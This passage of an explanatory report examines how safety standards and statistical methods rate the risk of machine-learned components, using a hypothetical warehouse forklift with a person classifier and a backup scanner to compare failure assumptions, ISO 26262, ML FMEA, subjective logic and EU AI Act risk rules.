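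Assuming failure gives a higher figure, 10⁻³ instead of the earlier 2 × 10⁻⁶, but it has the advantage of not requiring the two devices to fail independently, because both can never fail together more often than the scanner fails alone. The higher figure therefore also covers the case in which both devices miss people lying on the floor, where the injury probability was 6 × 10⁻⁵. Night work, hooded jackets and retraining can't raise it either, as long as they leave the scanner's failure rate and the severity of contacts unchanged. If one encounter in 1,000 involves a person on the floor, a scanner that misses all such people can't meet the stricter target of one failure in 50,000, so checking the scanner against that target would reveal the problem.

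Smith tried to use the same assumption to check control categories. He set software failures to 1, hardware failures to 10⁻⁴ and operator errors to 10⁻³, and calculated how likely the accident at the top of each fault tree was:

| What has to fail besides the software | Probability of the accident | Category in the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | autonomous |
| An operator | 10⁻³ | semi-autonomous |
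| Two independent devices | 10⁻⁸ | semi-autonomous or redundant |
| Three independent devices | 10⁻¹² | redundant |

From these, Smith derived a rule of thumb. Results between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁸ suggest semi-autonomous control, results below 10⁻⁸ suggest redundant control, and results between 10⁻³ and 1 need a closer look. For the forklift, the probability of a contact would be 0.01, so the rule does not determine whether the classifier is autonomous or semi-autonomous. The rule follows largely from the failure rates Smith assumed, and his third row shows that the same number can belong to two categories. He presents the rule as a rough approximation that needs more case studies.

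His own case study, an invented launching system that might fire by accident, is more revealing. With all software and firmware failure probabilities set to 1, the probability of an accidental launch was about 10⁻⁶. When he lowered the software failure probabilities to 0.1, it fell to about 4 × 10⁻¹², roughly 270,000 times lower. A tenfold change can have that effect only if the tree multiplies several software failures together as though they were independent. Programs written by the same team may well share mistakes, so even a modest claim about software reliability can make a system look far safer than it is, and setting the failure probabilities to 1 prevents this.

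A better classifier gets no credit under this assumption. A forklift comes out at 10⁻³ whether its classifier misses 0.2% of people or 20%, and even if it has no classifier. A manufacturer who looked only at this figure would have no reason to improve the classifier. Where there is no second safeguard, as with some diagnostic tests, the assumption makes almost any serious hazard unacceptable, even though a test that is usually right may save lives.

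The exceptions in the ISO guidance and the military handbook are part of the answer. If the manufacturer has tested the classifier under the conditions of use, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate, 0.46%, is a defensible worst case and gives 4.6 × 10⁻⁶. No such test exists for the cold store, so the engineer has to use 1 instead. A manufacturer who wants credit for the classifier therefore has to test it where people will use it, which seems fair.

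An engineer who assumes a failure probability of 1 must also decide what "failure" means. A classifier that always reports "no person" never causes a needless stop, so the calculation above leaves out injuries from hard braking. Those need a separate calculation in which every output is a false alarm. Cruise's taxi injured a woman further by pulling over after a wrong classification, and an analyst who asked only what happens when the software does nothing would have missed that hazard.

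### Severity, exposure and controllability on the road

MIL-STD-882E gives little guidance on which countermeasures suit which level of risk, so *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) proposes borrowing from ISO 26262, the main standard for failures of electronics and software in road vehicles. ISO 26262 rates a malfunction by how badly it could injure somebody (S1 to S3), how often the vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous (E1 to E4), and how hard it would be for the driver or others involved to avoid the harm (C1 to C3, where C3 is the hardest).

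The three answers determine a level from A to D, with D the most demanding. The standard lists the levels in a table, but adding the three numbers gives the same result: 10 is level D, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. Ordinary quality management is enough for totals below 7. Adding is more defensible than multiplying because several of the steps correspond roughly to factors of ten. For example, E3 covers situations that take up 1% to 10% of operating time, and E4 covers those that take up more than 10%.

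The engineer assumes the malfunction has occurred and rates what would follow, without counting the vehicle's own safeguards, so none of the three numbers is a failure rate. The standard sets numerical targets for random hardware failures, such as 10⁻⁸ per hour at level D, but for software the level determines only which development and test methods the developers should use.

ISO 26262 does not apply to forklifts, but a forklift can illustrate its method. A severe injury that the victim will probably survive is rated S2. The forklift meets people on every trip, so exposure is E4. People on foot have little time to react, so controllability is C3. The sum is 9, which gives level C. If the engineer rates exposure by time instead of frequency, 100 encounters of five seconds take up about 1.7% of an eight-hour shift, which lowers exposure to E3 and the result to level B. The method needs no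 error probability, but its result can depend on choices such as how to measure exposure.

Misclassification is also hard to address under a standard about malfunctions, because a classifier that misses a person may be working as its developers built it. A second standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from functions that are inadequate but not malfunctioning. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, builds on both standards and deals with learned components. It covers their safety requirements, data and error analysis, as well as the argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

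*Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) reports that ISO/PAS 8800 calls for analyses to ensure that developers apply engineering rigour and best practices throughout training, but that neither it nor the older standards prescribe specific techniques for this. The paper's proposal is meant to fill that gap.

### Scoring the steps of development

The proposal, which comes mainly from the self-driving truck company Torc, adapts a method from manufacturing called failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA. A team goes through a process step by step and records what could go wrong, why, and what would prevent it. It scores each failure on how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, then multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number. The team deals with the failures with the highest numbers first.

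Schmitt and colleagues apply this to the making of a model in eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback from use. Their free template comes with failures and countermeasures already filled in. At the first step, for example, the team may request too little data, and a clear definition of the problem makes this less likely. Late data collection can leave a model trained on the wrong season. For the forklift, three rows might look like this, with invented scores from 1 to 10:

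| Step | Possible failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect data requests | Nobody asks for images of people lying down | 9 | 3 | 8 | 216 |
| Collect data | The images include too few from the night shift | 9 | 6 | 4 | 216 |
| Deploy model | The forklift's computer is too slow for the model | 9 | 4 | 2 | 72 |

A priority of 216 isn't three times the risk of 72, just as with multiplied ranks in a risk matrix. Three scales from 1 to 10 also have a thousand combinations but only 120 different products, so quite different problems end up with the same number. If the team starts counting its night images, the detection score in the second row might fall from 4 to 2 and the priority to 108, but the classifier would be no better at night until somebody recorded more images and retrained it.

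A more basic limitation is that the occurrence score describes the development process. A 6 in the second row means that the team quite often collects too few night images. A classifier trained on those images might miss 1% or 10% of people at night, and the table doesn't show which.

Torc's *The ML FMEA Virtual Event* describes the ML FMEA as one tool among many that does not replace a hazard and risk analysis, and uses its priority numbers to compare one estimated risk with another. The published method was still a concept at that point, although Torc had begun trying it on a model of its own. *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) reports applications to self-driving vehicles and a humanoid robot. It adds a step for analysing hazards in the whole system and another for producing the correct labels. It also introduces new scoring criteria, because the traditional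 ones had proved ambiguous for machine learning.

### What aviation and medical regulators ask for

Aviation regulators have long based their requirements for software development on how severe a failure could be. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and its European counterpart, EASA, both accept DO-178C, an aircraft-software standard whose levels imply no failure rate. Software that could contribute to a catastrophic failure is level A and must meet 71 objectives, while level D software must meet 26. Level A also requires tests to cover the conditions and decisions in the code, which makes little sense for a neural network.

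Both regulators have published plans for machine learning. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA distinguishes models that stop learning before use from models that continue, and favours introducing the technology gradually, starting where the risk is lower. In a more detailed concept paper of March 2024, EASA sets objectives for a model's data, training and verification, which it calls "learning assurance". In addition to this process, EASA expects applicants to provide quantified bounds on how well the model generalises to new inputs, but the bounds that learning theory derives from training data are still too loose for most risk ratings. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on formal guidance for machine learning.

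The US Food and Drug Administration has moved in a similar direction. Under its 2005 guidance on medical software, manufacturers were to assume that a failure would occur and estimate the risk from severity alone, because traditional statistics could not supply a probability. The guidance that replaced it in 2023 still bases the amount of documentation on severity, with more recommended where a failure could cause death or serious injury before any safeguards are considered. A January 2025 draft on devices with artificial intelligence adds measurements of the model itself, including its error rate, with confidence intervals and separate results for groups of patients.

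### Does a careful process produce a low error rate?

Apart from the assumption of failure, all these methods rely to some extent on the idea, as Paul Schmitt said at Torc's event, that "if we have a quality process we'll have a quality model". Suppose two manufacturers carry out the same tasks with equal care, but one's classifier misses 0.2% of people and the other's, in a darker warehouse, misses 2%. With the same scanner, the second forklift injures people ten times as often, and its matrix entry is "investigate" instead of "accept". The process records can't show this difference, because the criticality index and completed checklists are the same for both.

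The military standard describes the tasks as the minimum needed to assess the software's contribution to risk. It does not present its index as a substitute for knowing how often the software fails. Every index from 1 to 4 includes safety testing, and manufacturers can count the misses when they run those tests. Treating a completed list of tasks as a low failure rate is the reader's mistake. It is probably a common temptation, because "index 1, all tasks complete" sounds like a result.

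The good safety record of airliners is some evidence that rigorous development works for conventional software. It is weak evidence that the same rigour works for a classifier, because developers can't completely specify, for example, what a person looks like, or learn much by reviewing the classifier's code.

The stronger case for process is that it can uncover causes of error that a test of moderate size would miss. If one encounter in 1,000 involves somebody lying down, the forklift's test probably included about two such encounters. A team that asks which postures the training images should cover can notice that people lying on the floor are missing before it trains the classifier, and can then order a few hundred images of them.

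## How can a decision be made when only a range of probabilities is defensible?

Adding images of people on the floor will probably improve the forklift's classifier, but nobody will know by how much until it is retested. Meanwhile, the manufacturer has to decide whether to sell a machine whose risk it knows only as a range. Based on the test already done, the miss rate could plausibly be anywhere between 0.055% and 0.51%, and the manufacturer knows very little about how often the scanner fails when the classifier has missed somebody.

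### Chance and ignorance

Even if the manufacturer knew that the classifier missed exactly 0.2% of people, or an average of one in 500 encounters, it couldn't predict whether the classifier would miss the next person. Engineers call this aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance. The manufacturer saw only four misses, so it also doesn't know the exact rate. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance and can be reduced by more testing. Lee (2015) points out in *Uncertainty in Demonstrating Requirements* that the evidence for a safety requirement often contains both.

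A single probability doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. Suppose a competitor's classifier has missed 4,000 people in two million encounters. Its measured miss rate is also 0.2%, but its 95% interval runs only from 0.194% to 0.206%. For the next encounter, the two classifiers pose about the same risk. But a company with twenty forklifts has 500,000 encounters a year. It can expect between about 930 and 1,070 misses with the competitor's classifier, and anything from 275 to 2,550 with the other one. Random variation mostly averages out over that many encounters, but uncertainty about the miss rate doesn't, because all twenty forklifts use the same classifier and so have the same unknown rate.

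Some statisticians object to assigning probabilities to an unknown but fixed rate, because the rate doesn't vary between trials. Others treat a probability as a person's degree of belief. Delseny and colleagues consider this second view the most suitable for handling uncertainty in a safety analysis, although they admit that it also has problems.

More testing of the same kind doesn't remove all ignorance. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023) uses the example of a camera system that sorts objects into classes such as cars and pedestrians. Further observation shows how well the system tells these apart, but if the developers left out a kind of object, they have to study the surroundings again and extend the model. The forklift's interval has the same limit, since it doesn't account for the cold store.

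### The forklift's range

A probability interval gives the lowest and highest probability that an assessor considers defensible, without treating any value in between as more likely than another. The forklift needs two of them. The miss rate runs from 0.055% to 0.51%. The scanner's failure rate after a miss runs from 1%, if the two devices fail independently, to 30%, if people lying on the floor defeat both. As before, one contact in ten causes a serious injury. The risk rises with both rates, so the two lower ends together give the lowest risk and the two upper ends the highest:

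| Miss rate | Scanner fails after 1% of misses | After 30% | After every miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.055% | 5.5 × 10⁻⁷, accept | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, investigate | 5.5 × 10⁻⁵, investigate |
| 0.2% | 2 × 10⁻⁶, accept | 6 × 10⁻⁵, investigate | 2 × 10⁻⁴, reduce |
| 0.51% | 5.1 × 10⁻⁶, accept | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, reduce | 5.1 × 10⁻⁴, reduce |

The probability of a serious injury therefore lies between 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per encounter, and the rating ranges from "improbable" to "probable". At 25,000 encounters a year, this means between one serious injury in about 73 years and almost four a year.

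The last column is for an assessor who knows nothing about how the two failures are related. If one device fails with probability *a* and the other with probability *b*, both fail together with a probability between

max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) and min(*a*, *b*).

With *a* = 0.51% and *b* = 1%, the upper limit is 0.51%, because the scanner could fail on every miss and still work in 99% of all encounters. This gives the ceiling of 5.1 × 10⁻⁴. The manufacturer has some evidence against that ceiling, because at that rate the test should have produced about ten contacts, and it produced none.

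There are two reasons to investigate dependence between the devices before the miss rate. Dependence widens the range by a factor of 30, compared with about 9 for the miss rate. More importantly, if the manufacturer could show that the scanner fails after only 1% of misses, the table's entry would be "accept" for every plausible miss rate. Knowing the exact miss rate would not determine the decision, because each row contains both "accept" and a stricter entry.

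Testing the two devices together also narrows both ranges. Suppose the manufacturer records 20,000 encounters, logs the scanner's response in each, and finds 40 misses, all of which the scanner catches. The interval for the miss rate shrinks to between 0.14% and 0.27%, and the 95% upper bound on the scanner's failure rate after a miss falls to about 7%. The upper end of the risk drops from 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ to about 2 × 10⁻⁵, which changes the entry from "reduce" to "investigate". One forklift would need almost ten months to record that many encounters, so it is better to start with an afternoon of tests using a dummy on the floor.

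The range has no confidence level because the interval for the miss rate comes from statistics, but the 30% comes from an imagined scenario. The four misses in the test would be compatible with a rate of up to 53%.

### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Subjective logic is a way of calculating with such incomplete knowledge. It describes an assessor's opinion about a claim by three shares that add up to 1: belief that the claim is true, disbelief, and uncertainty, which is the share that the evidence has not yet assigned to either. With *r* observations for the claim and *s* against it,

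belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2).

The 2 is a conventional weight that determines how fast uncertainty shrinks as evidence accumulates. An opinion also has a base rate, the probability that the assessor would give the claim without any evidence, usually 0.5. The expected probability of the claim is belief plus base rate times uncertainty. Three opinions about the forklift look like this:

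| Claim | For | Against | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier detects a person | 1,996 | 4 | 0.997 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.25% |
| The scanner stops the forklift after a miss | 4 | 0 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.333 | 17% |
| The classifier detects a person in the cold store | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |

The expected rate of 50% in the last row is only the base rate, and the uncertainty of 1 means it should not be taken as a measurement. The uncertainty about the scanner is more than 300 times that about the classifier, so by this method, too, the manufacturer should test the two devices together.

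With these settings, each opinion corresponds to the distribution that Bayesian inference would produce from a uniform prior, so the arithmetic is not new. Subjective logic adds rules for combining opinions. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, note that two opinions are independent in this logic if they rest on separate bodies of information. This differs from statistical independence, since separate tests of the classifier and the scanner can give independent opinions even if both devices fail on the same people. The rule for "both claims are true" multiplies the opinions, so an engineer who applied it to the devices' separate failure rates would reintroduce the assumption that they fail independently. The second row of the table avoids this because it covers the scanner's performance only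 after a miss.

Herd and colleagues used such opinions in CUBICS, the study of street images that found poor detection of people in fog. They formed one opinion from all the results pooled together and another by combining separate opinions for each kind of weather and time of day. Both gave an expected detection rate of 65%, but the second was 21 times as uncertain because it included the poorly tested situations and doubt about how often each situation occurs. Its uncertainty was still below 0.2%, so an engineer would learn more from the separate opinions than from their combination. For example, the data included only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. The measured detection rate is 0%, but the opinion has an expected rate of 33% and an uncertainty of 67%, which shows an engineer that the case needs more data.

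### How much is a detection rate of 98% worth?

Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, applied the method to a network that recognises German traffic signs. A car driving itself on a motorway should hand control back to the driver at roadworks, so missing a construction sign could be dangerous. The network found 470 of the 480 construction signs in the test, or 98%. The opinion about its detection rate is 0.975 belief, 0.021 disbelief and 0.004 uncertainty. From this they derive a 95% interval from 95.6% to 99.1%, and suggest using the lower end for safety. (Their formulas actually give 96.2% to 98.9% at 95% confidence. The published figures match a 99% interval.)

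They then use a rule called trust discounting to reduce their trust in this opinion in two steps. If an assessor trusts a source with belief *t*, the rule multiplies the source's belief and disbelief by *t* and assigns the rest to uncertainty.

The first discount is for calibration. The network was well calibrated, so *t* was 0.995. Even so, the discount roughly doubled the uncertainty, as if half the test signs had been thrown away, so the lower end of the interval fell from 95.6% to 94%.

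The second discount is for coverage, the share of possible combinations of conditions (such as fog, wet road and evening) that the data include. Herd and Burton tried several assumed values for coverage. The lower end fell to 91% with 99% coverage and to 70% with 90% coverage.

Herd and Burton conclude that a cautious assessor should assume a detection rate of at most 94%. A measured rate does deserve less trust if the test left out some conditions, but the size of their discounts is doubtful. Poor calibration doesn't change how many signs the network found, so it is unclear why it should make the count less certain. The discount for coverage seems too large. If the missing combinations made up a tenth of real use and the network missed every sign in them, a detection rate of 95.6% elsewhere would still give 86% overall, well above 70%. Herd and Burton acknowledge that their result expresses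 subjective trust and that experiments still have to test how well it matches the actual statistical uncertainty. *Safe AI* (2022) likewise argues that relying on any method of calculating confidence in a safety argument is unjustified without strong evidence that its numbers are trustworthy.

An assessor also needs a target to compare the result with. Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) use subjective logic to judge whether a learned function meets a numerical safety requirement. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) criticises work of this kind because it suggests that it could help to set such targets but doesn't explain how. For the forklift, the target from the fault tree was a miss rate of 0.08%. All but the lowest part of the plausible range lies above that.

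### Updating the range after the sale

Data from forklifts in use could narrow the range further. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach in a driving simulator on a network that detects traffic cones. Before the simulated drive, the network had found 2,334 cones and missed 106. During the drive, a monitor examined ten images at a time and counted a violation whenever the network had missed at least half of the nearby cones. Images without violations raised the belief that the network performs well, while each violation immediately shifted some of that belief to disbelief.

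This rule is designed to react more strongly to unfavorable evidence than Bayesian inference would. That makes it good for warning of problems, but the resulting opinion no longer estimates how often the network fails. The rule also assumes that successive groups of images are independent.

The monitor could count the misses because the simulator knew where every cone was. In a warehouse, a forklift has no equivalent record of where people are. Its log will contain a classifier miss if the scanner stops the vehicle for the missed person, but when both devices fail, nothing is logged unless the forklift touches the person. Ordinary monitoring is therefore weakest at detecting joint failures, which matter most for the rating.

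Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a more ambitious system that would update risk ratings throughout an AI system's life. It predicts how the AI system and its surroundings will interact and compares the prediction with what happens. If the two differ, it estimates whether the likely source is the data, the hardware or the model, and adjusts a separate risk rating for each. It can then restrict the use of the component with the worst rating.

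Banerjee and Raju define risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a period, but their system infers risk ratings from surprising behaviour rather than observing that quantity directly. They acknowledge that behaviour alone may not reveal which component is responsible. If the forklift failed to detect a person in an apparently empty aisle, for example, this might cause no surprise. They provide mathematical guarantees under stated assumptions and an illustrative example, but they do not list an experiment on a working system among their contributions.

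### Acting on the upper end, the average or the severity

If some probabilities in the range still lead to "accept" and others to "reduce" after all the testing the manufacturer can afford, it needs a rule for choosing between them. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) discuss several such rules for regulators, and the same rules work for a single machine.

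A cautious manufacturer acts on the upper end of the range. For the forklift, that is 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, so the manufacturer would have to reduce the risk before selling. This approach makes most sense when protection is cheap, such as a second scanner beam near the floor, and when many copies of a machine share the same unknown error rate. It also gives the manufacturer a reason to test, because more data usually lowers the upper end. However, the manufacturer may pay for protection nobody needs or keep a useful product off the market. The result also depends on how pessimistic a scenario the assessor includes, and it is nearly always possible to think of a worse one.

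Someone who makes many unrelated decisions, such as an insurer, has a good reason to act on the average, since overestimates and underestimates then partly cancel. The average also makes it possible to weigh the risk against the cost of reducing it. Using the expected failure rates from the opinions above, the forklift's average risk is

0.0025 × 0.167 × 0.1 = 4.2 × 10⁻⁵,

which is "occasional", and the entry is "investigate". But the average needs a weight for every value in the range, and somebody has to choose those weights. If the assessor starts from a base rate of 99% for the scanner, its usual success rate, instead of 50%, the average falls to 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ and the entry becomes "accept". The test data are the same, yet the result is fifty times lower. Gasiola and colleagues add that multiplying by a very low probability can make even an extreme harm look like a minimal risk.

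Under a severity-first rule, the assessor ignores probability at first and sorts the hazards by how bad the harm would be. The assessor then looks more closely only at hazards above a certain severity, and may estimate their probability. This suits a regulator who has to sort thousands of products with few staff, and it works when nobody can measure the probability. For the forklift, it would mean studying collisions with people before needless stops. But the assessor can overlook small harms that happen very often, and cannot tell from severity alone whether a forklift with a scanner is safer than one without.

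Gasiola and colleagues suggest that regulators may want to combine such rules. The manufacturer could also combine them, using severity to select the hazards that need work, the upper end of the probability range to decide whether the forklift is ready for sale, and the average to choose between two designs that both pass.

### What counts as risk under the EU AI Act?

The EU's AI Act defines risk almost exactly as Guide 51 does, as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. It prohibits systems with unacceptable risk, imposes duties on high-risk ones and leaves most others alone. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as assisting judges, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters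 Into Force*).

A provider whose system falls under a listed use can sometimes avoid the duties by concluding that the system poses no significant risk. Gasiola and colleagues found no official method for calculating that risk in the Commission's original impact assessment or its later guidelines.

Part of the difficulty is that the Act doesn't specify which event the probability refers to. A single interaction with an AI system rarely causes harm, but the chance that at least one does within a year can be high. With the forklift's original figures, the probability of a serious injury is two in a million per encounter, but a company with twenty forklifts has about a 63% chance of at least one serious injury in a year. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of social media posts, which may each affect a user's mental health only slightly, but whose effects add up.

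Assessors are equally free to choose how they treat unmeasured probabilities. They can use an upper confidence bound to be cautious or a lower one to avoid unnecessary regulation. An assessor who equates probability with observed frequency can even assign zero probability to a harm that has never occurred. Using the observed frequency would reward a provider for collecting little data. If the forklift's true miss rate is 0.2%, a test of ten encounters would have a 98% chance of producing no misses. The estimated miss rate would then be zero, while the 95% upper confidence bound would be 26%.

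Gasiola and colleagues read the Act as putting severity first. It restricts the police's use of live facial recognition in public places because this interferes severely with people's rights, regardless of how likely the harm is. Probability becomes relevant later, when a provider argues that a listed system poses no significant risk. This reading fits the structure of the Act, but severity alone doesn't explain all of its rules. For example, the Act bans emotion recognition at work but permits it for medical or safety reasons. Gasiola and colleagues therefore consider severity and also balance the system's purpose and the costs of regulation. Some prohibitions also depend on how likely a harm is, which the researchers interpret as a second step after judging severity.

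Gasiola and colleagues warn mainly about "risk hacking", in which a provider chooses whichever method gives a low rating. They argue from incentives and don't report cases in which providers have done this. The forklift's manufacturer, for example, could use the same test to defend reporting either 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ serious injuries per encounter or almost four per forklift per year. They recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations, so that a regulator would see both figures.
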